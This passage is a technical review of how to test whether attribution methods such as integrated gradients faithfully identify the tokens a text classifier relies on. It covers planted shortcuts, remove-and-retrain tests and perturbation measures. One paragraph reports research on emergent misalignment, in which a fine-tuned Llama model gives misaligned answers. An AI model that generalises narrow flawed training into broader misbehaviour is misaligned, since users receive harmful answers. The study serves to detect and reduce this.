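Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, planted a simpler shortcut and got a much worse result. They added "dragon" or "lizard" to 30% of the training sentences in a version of SST2, one word for each label, and fine-tuned BERT on the data. The planted word had the highest score only 12.1% of the time with the plain gradient and 13.5% with IG, so a developer relying on either method would usually have missed the shortcut.

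Bastings and colleagues blame Pezeshkpour and colleagues' decision to score each token by averaging the coordinates of its vector. Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose the average because it can be negative and so can show which words count against a prediction. When Bastings and colleagues averaged BERT's gradients, precision for single tokens in SST2 was 0.41 with logits. Taking the norm of the same gradients gave 0.99.

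This explains much of the gradient's failure, but not all of it, since 0.41 is still more than three times 12.1%. It explains IG's failure less well, because IG's standard formula gives the same ranking with the mean as with the sum. The mean could only have hurt IG if the multiplication by the difference from the baseline was left out. A bad baseline may be a better explanation, since IG with a baseline of zero vectors reached only 0.29 in the corresponding test by Bastings and colleagues.

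The two experiments also planted their shortcuts differently. Pezeshkpour and colleagues put each shortcut word in sentences that already had the label it was meant to signal. A model could learn to classify "a wonderful dragon film" from "wonderful" and pay little attention to "dragon", so a method that correctly ranked "wonderful" first would be scored as wrong. The model's accuracy of 90.3% doesn't show whether it used the shortcut, because BERT does about as well on this task without one. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by making the shortcut determine the label even when the rest of the text pointed to a different one.

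The dispute over how to reduce a vector to one score still matters in practice. *DBR* (2025), a method for making language models less dependent on shortcuts, computes IG on the predicted probability, takes the norm of each token's attribution vector, and treats the highest-scoring tokens as shortcuts. None of the IG configurations that Bastings and colleagues tested on BERT used a norm, and with the mask baseline, probabilities gave lower precision than logits. Their results don't show whether combining probabilities with a norm works, but they are a good reason to test it before assuming that the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the model relies on.

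### One run and the top of the ranking

All the results from Bastings and colleagues come from a single checkpoint and a single run per setting, so small differences, such as 0.71 against 0.77, and some of the odder results may be due to chance. For example, IG with the mask baseline found single tokens more often in IMDB's long reviews (0.99) than in SST2's short sentences (0.71), although most methods do worse on longer texts. Without further runs, nobody can tell whether this difference comes from the datasets or from chance in training.

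The main finding for BERT is more reliable. Gradient norm led on eight of nine models, often by a wide margin, and each model was fine-tuned separately for one combination of dataset and shortcut. The nine models are not fully independent, because they all started from the same pretrained weights.

Both metrics use only how the tokens rank by attribution, so unlike mass accuracy they do not measure how much of the attribution went to the shortcut. The ranking is enough for a developer scanning for the top few words, but not for someone who wants to know how much of the prediction was due to the shortcut.

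The ranking also depends on the sign of each token's score. The researchers ranked tokens by how much they contributed towards the prediction, so tokens with large negative scores went to the bottom. Gradient norm has no negative scores, so it avoids this problem. There is some evidence that signs affected the results. With gradient × input on the LSTM, a reader of IMDB reviews had to go through an average of 212 tokens to find both parts of the token-in-context shortcut, compared with 161 in a random order. To do worse than random, the method must often have given a shortcut token a strongly negative score.

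A faithful signed method can give one of the two special tokens a negative score. Suppose a model solves the ordered pair by treating each special token as evidence for its own class and giving the first more weight. In "zeroa … onea", the second token then counts against the prediction and should get a negative score, but precision@2 would count this as a miss. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of their scores would show how often IG gave both special tokens large scores with opposite signs. Signs matter much less in the single-token test, where the only special token determines the label and so should get a positive score. IG with the mask baseline still missed that token in about 30% of texts on two of the three datasets, so signs can't explain all of its failures.

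### Invented tokens and natural cues

"Zeroa" is unlike anything in real text. The model learned its embedding only from the training texts with planted tokens, and the planted rule has no exceptions. A method could therefore score well by picking out strange tokens. The original texts with a single special token would be a useful control. If gradient norm also ranked "zeroa" first in texts where the token has no effect on the label, its near-perfect results would be weaker evidence that it is faithful.

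In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022) compared planted shortcuts with natural ones, which are messier, on BERT. Ebert and Filippova had also worked on the study with Bastings. For each text, the team kept the five tokens with the highest scores, then grouped texts with similar tokens. If the attributions are good, texts in which the model uses the same shortcut should end up in the same group. The team measured the share of texts in the best group that contained the shortcut (precision) and the share of all texts with the shortcut that were in that group (recall).

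| Shortcut | Gradient norm: precision, recall | IG: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Planted pair of tokens in SST2 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.85 |
| Numerical ratings in IMDB | 0.98, 0.50 | 0.13, 0.16 |

IG did well on the planted shortcut but failed on the natural one. About 10% of the reviews (245 of 2,500) contained ratings, so a group in which 13% did is hardly better than a random selection. On this evidence, the results on planted tokens overstated how well IG worked on a real cue.

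The comparison has its own weaknesses. Ebert and colleagues found the 245 reviews by searching for phrases such as "3 out of 10", but did not check whether BERT relied on the rating in each one. Grouping is also a demanding test, because IG might include the rating among the top five tokens and the reviews could still be split into several groups if the other four tokens differ.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues report a result that fits this last possibility. They also looked for ratings in IMDB reviews, using BERT, but only checked whether a rating was among the five highest-scored tokens. IG succeeded 78% of the time and their averaged gradient 64%. The two studies used different forms of the gradient, so they don't contradict each other about which method is better. Together they suggest that IG can often detect a natural shortcut without making it stand out.

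The same researchers used IG to look for unknown shortcuts in a classifier of hateful and offensive tweets. They added up each token's scores over the misclassified tweets, excluding words on a list of hate speech. The highest totals went to "you", "the", "@" and several punctuation marks. Replacing these tokens with the mask token changed between 7% and 14% of the predictions, depending on the token, while masking a random token changed 1.8%. IG had therefore found tokens that influenced the model, even though nobody had planted a shortcut. However, a full stop may occur several times in a tweet, so masking every one could alter more of the text than masking one random token.

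Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether people could use the highlights. They planted common adjectives, first names or pronouns in IMDB reviews and showed nine graduate students ten misclassified reviews at a time. The students identified 31.6% of the planted cues with IG, and 47.0% with a method that highlights words in the training examples that most influenced the prediction. They could also test their own inputs on the model, so these figures measure usefulness as well as the quality of the highlights. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that shortcuts made of ordinary words are much harder to find than "zeroa".

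### Carrying the results over to other models

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, accept that planted shortcuts are a valid test for the models that learned them, but object to applying the results elsewhere. Bastings and colleagues found that a method's faithfulness depends on the model and the task. If so, a result on a BERT model with a planted shortcut can't show how faithful the same method is on another model trained on unaltered data.

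This is a good reason not to read the BERT results as a general recommendation of gradient norm, and the LSTM results already show that such a recommendation could be badly wrong. It weakens the negative conclusion about IG less. Anyone who claims that IG reliably finds the tokens a text classifier uses has to explain why it missed so many of them on BERT when a much simpler method found them in the same test. Bastings and colleagues say that other kinds of shortcut would need a new test, and developers can run the protocol on the architecture they actually use.

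No one seems to have published a repeat of the full protocol on a recent large language model. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) ran the closest later test in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, using GPT-2 and planting ordinary names instead of invented tokens. In the training data, one actor's name appeared only in positive film reviews and another's only in negative ones. They considered the earlier planted shortcuts too extreme to show how strongly a cue affects a model, so they varied how often the names appeared.

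Swapping names in the test reviews measured how much the model relied on the shortcuts. In one set of models, the shortcuts appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews was 84% with the original names and 54% with the "bad" actor's name. On negative reviews, the "good" actor's name reduced accuracy from 70% to 33%. The names therefore changed many predictions, but not all. When 1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the model relied on it almost completely.

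For the attribution test, Eshuijs and colleagues inserted either the "bad" actor's name or a random name of the same length and gender into 1,000 positive reviews. They measured how often the shortcut name scored higher than a random one, so a method could not do well by giving every name a high score. The tests with invented tokens lacked this control. IG separated the two kinds of name less well than LIME did, whether the shortcut was rare or common. It also did worse than a new method that traces the output back through particular attention heads. Eshuijs and colleagues designed that method after studying how GPT-2 processed these same shortcuts, so LIME is the fairer comparison.

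They used the size of the scores and ignored the sign, so signs can't explain IG's poor result here, but the baseline might. They describe their settings for LIME but not the baseline or number of steps for IG, both of which can matter a great deal. GPT-2 also has no mask token, which was IG's best overall baseline on BERT. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that a model generating text from left to right never learns to treat zero vectors or padding tokens as missing information. The mask token's improvement on BERT may therefore be unavailable on most current language models.

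Lee and colleagues' trigger-word test used a newer architecture, Llama. IG gave the trigger only 4% of its attribution, but this figure can't be compared directly with precision scores, because the trigger could still have had the highest score of any token.

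## Removing important tokens and retraining

Planted shortcuts provide a known answer, but only for a model trained on altered data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test that works on an ordinary dataset and needs no list of correct features. The experimenter removes the features that an attribution method ranks highest in each training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. The experimenter then repeats the process with randomly chosen features. If the method has found the features that matter, accuracy should fall further than after random removal.

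### Why the model is retrained

Removing the features and rerunning the original model takes less compute than retraining, but the model may fail only because it was not trained on damaged inputs. To measure how large this effect can be, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than the loss of information.

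Integrated gradients (IG) had appeared to work on these images without retraining, but with retraining it did worse than random removal on all three image datasets, at every level of removal from 10% to 90%. The plain gradient did no better. This was partly because of how the researchers ranked the pixels. When they squared the scores, so that pixels with strongly negative scores also ranked high, both methods did slightly better than random removal. They ran IG with a black image as the baseline and 25 steps, and did not test on text.

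### Redundant words

Text is often redundant, as in the positive review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a model classifies this review from "great" alone, and an attribution method correctly ranks "great" first. ROAR masks "great" and trains a new model, which learns to use "liked" instead. Accuracy hardly changes, just as it would if the method had wrongly ranked "movie" first.

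Hooker and colleagues recognised this problem. They recommended removing features in several stages and looking for a sharp drop in accuracy once the last redundant feature is removed. But ROAR uses the original ranking at every stage. If the original model did not use "liked", a faithful method need not rank it second, so ROAR may not remove the word until a late stage.

To deal with redundancy, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022) changed the procedure to compute new scores after each round of masking. They describe this version, Recursive ROAR, in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*.

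1. Train a model on the full texts and score every token.
2. Mask the highest-scored tokens, for example the top 10%, in every text.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Score the remaining tokens with the new model, mask the next 10%, and repeat until every token is masked.

In the example, the second model has to rely on "liked". A faithful method then ranks that word first, so the next round masks it and performance falls.

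The Recursive ROAR paper validates the procedure on an artificial problem with 16 features, four of which are informative and redundant. A simplified version shows how much recomputing the scores can help. Suppose any one of the four features is enough to predict the label, the model uses only one of them, and the experimenter removes one feature at a time. A faithful method ranks the used feature first and has no basis for ordering the other 15. Under ordinary ROAR, the last informative feature disappears, on average, at the 13th removal. With a random ranking it disappears at removal 13.6 on average, so the test barely distinguishes a perfectly faithful method from guessing. Under Recursive ROAR, the scores are recomputed for each new model, which has to use one of the remaining informative features, so a faithful method removes all four in four removals.

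### The summary score

Recursive ROAR produces two curves, one for the attribution method and one for random masking. Madsen and colleagues reduce them to a single number. Let $r$ be the share of tokens masked, $p(r)$ the performance after masking the tokens that the method ranks highest, and $b(r)$ the performance after masking random tokens. Then

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

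The numerator is the area between the two curves. The denominator is the largest possible area, which a method would achieve if performance fell to its final level as soon as masking began.

Here is an invented example with accuracy measured at five points.

| Share masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 90 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 50 |
| Method A | 90 | 70 | 62 | 55 | 50 |
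| Method B | 90 | 88 | 80 | 70 | 50 |

The gaps between random masking and method A are 0, 15, 13, 10 and 0. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25 × (15 + 13 + 10) = 9.5. The largest possible gaps are 40, 35, 25, 15 and 0. Each end point counts half, so their area is 0.25 × (20 + 35 + 25 + 15) = 23.75. Method A therefore scores 100 × 9.5 / 23.75 = 40. Method B scores about −14, because the retrained models do better without its chosen tokens than without random ones.

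On many tasks, even the best method cannot score 100. If a long review contains twenty words of praise, masking a few of them will not bring accuracy down to chance. A score of 57 on one dataset and 35 on another therefore need not mean the method is less faithful on the second. Comparing methods on the same dataset and architecture is safer.

### Eight datasets and two architectures

Madsen and colleagues applied Recursive ROAR to a bidirectional LSTM with attention and to RoBERTa, training each with five random seeds. They used eight datasets:

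- **SST and IMDB** contain film reviews.
- **SNLI** contains pairs of sentences. The model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.
- **bAbI-1, bAbI-2 and bAbI-3** contain computer-generated stories with a question about each. Answering takes one, two or three facts from the story.
- **Anemia and Diabetes** contain hospital notes from which the model predicts a diagnosis.

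For SNLI and bAbI, they masked only the first sentence or the story. The second sentence or the question stayed visible throughout.

The table gives the scores for RoBERTa, with 95% intervals in brackets, from Madsen and colleagues' later paper, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. All three methods ranked tokens by the absolute value of their importance scores.

| Dataset | IG | Gradient norm | Gradient × input |
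|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 56.7 (55.6 to 57.7) | 50.7 (49.9 to 51.8) | 41.0 (40.5 to 41.4) |
| IMDB | 35.1 (33.4 to 37.5) | 25.4 (23.4 to 28.5) | 16.9 (13.9 to 18.0) |
| SST | 32.9 (31.4 to 34.7) | 26.1 (23.9 to 27.7) | 18.6 (14.0 to 22.7) |
| bAbI-1 | 48.2 (42.5 to 52.3) | 64.2 (61.6 to 66.8) | 52.1 (48.4 to 53.9) |
| bAbI-2 | 42.0 (37.2 to 45.8) | 57.8 (55.8 to 59.8) | 48.1 (44.6 to 51.3) |
| bAbI-3 | −27.9 (−77.0 to −9.9) | 34.0 (18.9 to 48.6) | 22.4 (10.0 to 38.3) |
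| Anemia | 12.5 (5.5 to 23.8) | 18.2 (4.4 to 30.0) | 8.8 (−14.0 to 31.5) |
| Diabetes | 26.1 (1.0 to 38.1) | 57.9 (38.1 to 72.3) | 53.4 (24.1 to 76.6) |

IG came first on SNLI and both sets of film reviews, and its intervals there do not overlap with those of the other methods. It came last on the three bAbI tasks, clearly behind gradient norm on each. On bAbI-1 and bAbI-2, however, its interval overlaps with that of gradient × input, so its last place there may be due to chance. On bAbI-3 its whole interval is below zero, but the interval is so wide that the size of the failure is uncertain. The Anemia results don't support any ranking.

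The architecture also mattered. On SNLI, IG scored 56.7 with RoBERTa but −13.9 with the LSTM. On SST, it was the best method with the LSTM too, scoring 37.8. IG's performance therefore depends on the combination of model and dataset, not on either alone. Madsen and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model, and Bastings and colleagues concluded the same from their experiments with planted shortcuts.

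The two studies may fit a common pattern. Gradient norm beat IG when a few tokens determined the answer, as with RoBERTa on bAbI stories and BERT on planted shortcuts. IG did better with RoBERTa on film reviews, where many words can each contribute a little. IG may be better at ranking many modest contributions than at identifying a decisive token, which would explain these results. But on LSTMs IG found single planted tokens almost perfectly, so this explanation, if it is right at all, can apply only to transformers.

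IG's advantage on RoBERTa also requires roughly fifty times as much computation as a plain gradient, and Recursive ROAR needs scores for the training texts as well as the test texts. SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs, so a single round with a single seed requires about 27 million gradient calculations before any retraining. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues built 540 altered datasets for their image experiments and trained five networks on each.

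### Masks that give away the label

Masking can add information as well as remove it. Suppose a method scores words by how much they support the correct label, and consider these two reviews:

- Positive: "The plot is dull but the acting is great."
- Negative: "The acting is great but the plot is dull."

A faithful method masks "great" in the positive review and "dull" in the negative one. A new model trained on such texts can learn that a review is positive if it still contains "dull" and negative if it still contains "great". It may classify the masked reviews perfectly, in which case the method gets a low or even negative score despite identifying the right words.

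Ranking by the size of the scores, as in the RoBERTa results above, makes this leak less likely, because "great" and "dull" can both rank high in both reviews. But the positions of the masks can still reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Masking the pixels that a good attribution method ranks highest hides the object, but the retrained classifier can still get the answer from the location of the mask.

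They describe the problem using mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the correct label, $M$ the pattern of masks and $x'$ the masked input. If the new model can see exactly where the masks are, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(M; C) + I(x'; C \mid M)$$

The left side is everything the masked input reveals about the label, which limits the accuracy a new model can reach. The first term on the right is the leak, meaning what the mask pattern alone reveals about the label. The second term is what the remaining features add once the mask pattern is known, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Text with a visible mask token meets the condition exactly, because the input shows which positions are masked. Random masks reveal nothing about the label, so their first term is zero and the leak raises only the method's curve.

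Computing the scores for the model's predicted label instead of the correct label removes part of the problem. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that features chosen this way cannot, on average, predict the correct label better than the complete input does, whereas features chosen using the correct label can. The mask pattern may still reveal the original model's prediction, which for an accurate model is usually the correct label.

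The same selection can mislead people who read the highlights. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a hospital note records that a patient "denies chest pain". If the highlights omit "denies" because it is evidence against readmission, a patient with a 55% chance of readmission may appear to have an 80% chance.

For images, Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by filling each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the mask hard to see. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this relies on properties of images and doesn't carry over to other kinds of data. Blending works for pixels because neighbouring ones tend to be similar, but words such as "the" and "was" can't be blended to replace a missing word.

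Madsen and colleagues acknowledge in the later paper that Recursive ROAR leaks the correct label, and they suspect that this made its curves oscillate. Because leakage raises performance after masking, it tends to make a method look less faithful than it is. IG's negative score on SNLI with the LSTM (−13.9) is therefore weaker evidence about its faithfulness than its positive score with RoBERTa (56.7). The negative score may mean that IG chose unimportant words, or that its masks helped the retrained models guess the label.

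### What retraining can show about the original model

ROAR never uses the original model to measure the effect of removing a feature. It measures whether a new model can learn the task without that feature, which is a different question from whether the original model used it. The difference appears even in the artificial data with which Hooker and colleagues defended retraining. Each example is a list of 16 numbers,

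$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. The vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are fixed, while $z$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features carry any information about $z$. The term $\mathbf{d}\eta$ is strong noise that affects all 16.

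Hooker and colleagues tested what they regarded as the worst possible ranking, in which the twelve uninformative features are removed first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking had been good, but with retraining it stayed level until they began to remove informative features. They took this to show that only ROAR had revealed the ranking was bad.

But a model can use the twelve features to cancel the noise, which makes them suppressor variables, like "Aunt" in the gender-labelled sentences. A version with three features and no $\epsilon$ shows how:

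$$x_1 = \frac{z}{10} + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \frac{2z}{10} + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

One model might compute $10(x_1 - x_3)$, which equals $z$. If $x_3$ is set to zero, its output becomes $z + 10\eta$, which is mostly noise. A retrained model can compute $10(x_2 - x_1)$ instead, which also equals $z$, so it loses no accuracy. A faithful attribution for the first model would credit $x_3$, but ROAR would count this as a mistake.

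A ranking can also do well in ROAR without containing any information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, using two random binary features and a label that always equals the first. Suppose the attributions rank the first feature higher for half of the models and the second feature higher for the rest. Replacing them all with the fixed rule "the first feature matters most" discards all their information about the models. The ROAR result still improves, because the experimenter now always removes the feature that determines the label.

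Song and colleagues found a similar effect on real images. Blurring the attribution maps cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurry maps remove whole patches, which a new classifier fills in less easily than scattered pixels. The study did not test text, but an equivalent test would spread each word's score over its neighbours so that whole phrases are masked. If that raised IG's score, some of the differences between methods might come from how their scores cluster rather than from how faithful they are.

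Retraining is the right experiment when the question is about training itself. *TAME* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of flawed answers starts to misbehave more widely. A fine-tuned Llama model gave misaligned answers 8.6% of the time. Leaving a random 40% of the tokens out of the training signal only reduced this to 8.0%, while leaving out the 40% with the highest attributions reduced it to 0.4%. ROAR also uses random removal as a comparison, but in *TAME* the retrained model is the one being studied.

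Recursive ROAR is less suited to explaining a model already in use, because each round moves further from that model. By the halfway point, the scores come from a model trained on texts with half of their tokens masked. The final number describes how IG performs over a series of models with the same architecture and dataset. A developer can use it to choose a method for RoBERTa on film reviews, but it can't show that IG is faithful to one particular trained copy.

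On bAbI-3, IG scored −27.9 under Recursive ROAR. Madsen and colleagues later repeated the masking on a RoBERTa model trained from the start to accept masked text, which needed no retraining, and IG scored 100.9. The two scores belong to different models, and training with masks may itself make a model easier to explain. Still, the bAbI-3 task and IG alone can't explain the poor result under Recursive ROAR.

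## Perturbation tests without retraining, from classifiers to generative models

Recursive ROAR trains a new model after every round of masking, so its scores come from retrained models rather than the model being explained. It takes less compute to delete or replace the highest-scored tokens, run the original model again and record how its output changes. Sanyal and Ren, and later Enguehard, used such tests to compare integrated gradients (IG) with their own variants of it. The main weakness of these tests is that the altered text may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

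### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most of these tests use one of two measures, which a 2020 benchmark called ERASER made standard. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text $x$, and let $R$ be the highest-scored tokens, for example the top 20%. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_R)$$

where $x \setminus R$ is the text without those tokens and $x_R$ is those tokens alone. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the prediction should suffer when the important tokens go. Sufficiency should be low, because little should be lost when only they remain.

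*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigns "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.06, which is good. Suppose that deleting those two words instead leaves "a witty movie" at 0.74. Comprehensiveness is then only 0.04, which looks bad. The two measures disagree about the same attribution because "witty" can keep the probability high without the other two words.

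### When the altered text misleads

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) scored tokens using IG with a zero-vector baseline and 30 steps. They then replaced the tokens with the unknown-word token, starting with the highest-scoring one. The table shows the results for one excerpt from a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words".

| Words replaced so far | Probability of "positive" |
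|---|---|
| none | 99.1% |
| beautiful | 97.6% |
| beautiful, images | 96.4% |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7% |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The | 86.0% |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The, and | 94.8% |

Comprehensiveness falls from 27.4 percentage points after three replacements to 4.3 after five, when "The" and "and" are also replaced. Those two replacements can't have made "beautiful" any less important to the original prediction. The score fell because the model was now labelling an almost empty text, and it labels such texts positive. It gave even the single word "words" a 94.6% probability of being positive.

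Models differ in the label they default to when tokens are masked. On comments by Wikipedia editors, a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier were about equally accurate, but RoBERTa kept its original label throughout the masking for 86% of comments, and BERT for only 9%. Crothers and colleagues summarised this with a fidelity score, which is higher when fewer tokens have to be masked before the label changes. BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8. RoBERTa's low score may just reflect good behaviour, rather than show that it is harder to explain than BERT, because about 91% of these comments are harmless and deleting words from a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic.

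They also compared the models' internal representations of masked and ordinary texts. For short film reviews, masking only two tokens moved the representations far from those of the original data. They conclude that masking tests can compare explanations of one model but can't compare models. The first claim is slightly too strong. Using one model removes differences between defaults, but a method's score can still rise or fall because the words it leaves behind form an odd text that the model labels unpredictably.

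### Training a model to accept masks

One repair is to include masked text in fine-tuning, so that it is no longer unusual input for the model. Madsen and colleagues did this with RoBERTa in their work on faithfulness measurable models. In half of each training batch, they masked a random share of each text's tokens, from 0% to 100%. They left the other half unmasked so that the model would still learn the ordinary task.

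Mask training did not reduce ordinary performance on the 16 datasets tested. When every token is masked, a classifier should do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common label. Mask-trained models met this standard, but normally fine-tuned models did worse. In a statistical test of the models' internal activations, masked texts fell consistently within the familiar range only after mask training, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. Such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that none remain.

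They then ran Recursive ROAR without retraining and reported the same score, on which 100 means that performance fell to its final level immediately. The table gives results for short film reviews (SST-2) and for stories with a question that takes two facts to answer (bAbI-2). "Signed" rankings put tokens that support the prediction first, while "absolute" rankings ignore the sign.

| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
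|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Gradient × input, absolute | 23.5 | 92.0 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −12.2 | 65.7 |
| IG, absolute | 45.3 | 98.3 |
| IG, signed | 105.6 | 136.3 |
| Occlusion, absolute | 54.9 | 96.3 |
| Occlusion, signed | 171.3 | 136.0 |
| Search for the most damaging order | 187.3 | 139.2 |

Signed methods can exceed 100 because masking only the supporting words leaves the opposing ones, which can push the model to the wrong label. This makes it unfair to compare signed IG with gradient norm, which has no sign. Neither absolute IG nor gradient norm is clearly better, since their intervals overlap on both datasets.

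The comparison with signed gradient × input is fairer, because both methods use signs to mark which words support the prediction. On SST-2, masking words according to the signs from gradient × input did worse than masking at random, while masking according to IG's signs did very well. So on this model, averaging gradients along the path seems to have got the signs right where a single gradient got them wrong.

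Occlusion beat IG by a wide margin on SST-2, but tests that remove words favour occlusion, and the search in the last row optimises the test score directly. A larger limit is that the test requires a model trained this way. It can't be applied to an ordinary classifier already in use, so Madsen and colleagues couldn't check how much of IG's success came from the special training.

### Agreement and validity

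*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an August 2026 report, extends mask training from fine-tuning to pretraining. It defines faithfulness by two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that $|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$, where $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the output logit after an intervention, $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change the scores imply and $\xi$ is a tolerance. Validity means that training has prepared the model for the altered input.

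The report argues that perturbation methods on ordinary models fail on validity, as the film-review example suggests. It also argues that gradient methods fail on agreement, because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes while people want to know what happens when a word is removed.

The second criticism needs refining for IG. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), IG gives each input a score of ½, but removing either one lowers the output by 1, so agreement fails for any tolerance below ½. Removing both inputs also lowers the output by 1, which equals the sum of the scores. Completeness guarantees this equality for every model when the baseline replaces the whole input, so IG always agrees with that intervention. The intervention can also be valid if the baseline consists of masks and the model was trained on masked inputs, but users rarely ask about it.

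### Replacing words with natural text

Most generative models are not trained with mask tokens. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) therefore used a second language model, the editor, to insert fluent text where words are removed.

They trained the editor to restore texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens hidden, given each text's label. In the test, they hide the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest and ask the editor to fill them in so that the text fits a different label, which might turn a positive review into a negative one. If the classifier doesn't change its answer, they hide another 10%, up to half the text. A better attribution method should need fewer changes.

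The classifier was Gemma-2b, a small generative model from Google, in two versions: one fine-tuned for each task, and one tuned only to follow instructions. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an altered text as off-distribution if the model predicted it less well than 99% of the originals. For the instruction-tuned version, altering the tokens that gradient norm picked out made 97.5% of texts off-distribution with the unknown-word token, 19.9% with plain deletion, and between 1.4% and 8.3% with an editor. For the fine-tuned version, hardly any altered texts were off-distribution, perhaps because fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to style.

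The table shows the average percentage of tokens hidden with one of the three editors. Texts whose label never changed count as 50%. KernelSHAP, like LIME, fits a linear model to randomly altered copies of the text.

| Method | Fine-tuned: short reviews | Fine-tuned: long reviews | Fine-tuned: news | Instruction: short reviews | Instruction: long reviews | Instruction: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
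| Gradient norm | 33.4 | 31.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 42.3 | 46.6 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Occlusion | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| IG | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Random order | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

Integrated gradients performed close to random in almost every setting. No method did much better on news articles, but gradient norm and occlusion clearly did on film reviews with the fine-tuned model.

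The settings may partly explain IG's poor result. IG ran with a zero baseline and only five steps, far below the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. The way the scores were normalized can also change which tokens rank highest. To explain why the model chose one label over another, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed IG for each label, divided each vector of scores by its Euclidean norm, and then subtracted one from the other. Suppose two tokens score 4 and 2 for the chosen label and 1 and 0 for the other. Plain subtraction gives 3 and 2, which ranks the first token higher, but dividing first gives −0.11 and 0.45, which ranks the second higher. KernelSHAP, the only other method whose scores were combined this way, also did no better than random on the fine-tuned model. Because IG is linear, running it directly on the difference between the two logits would have avoided the problem.

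### Comparing with random tokens

Deleting 80% of a text harms almost any prediction, so a raw score says little until one knows how random tokens would have done. Basu and Chakraborty build this comparison into the test. They keep the top 20% of tokens, alter the rest and compute

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{altered}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(x) - s(\text{empty})}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its prediction. They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size, and the share of random sets that the attribution beats is its win rate.

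They also alter the text in two ways, by deleting tokens or by swapping in tokens from other texts. In the "gorgeous, seductive" example, an empty input scores 0.50, so deletion gives a retention of (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. Swapping gives 0.39 and 68%. The gap can be much larger in real results. For attention weights on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with swapping, so running only one version could have led to a confident but wrong conclusion.

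Across seven generative models and four English datasets, 18 of 56 deletion settings had win rates below 50%, meaning that the attribution did worse than random. Fourteen of these used gradients and four used attention. The gradient method was not IG, so these results are not evidence against IG. Basu and Chakraborty left IG out for models of 7 billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory, and they report no IG results for the smaller generative models either.

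Their table of results for IG on BERT doesn't support their description of those results as strong. IG did not have the best sufficiency on any of five datasets, and the share of texts on which it beat random tokens by a statistically significant margin was 0% on all five.

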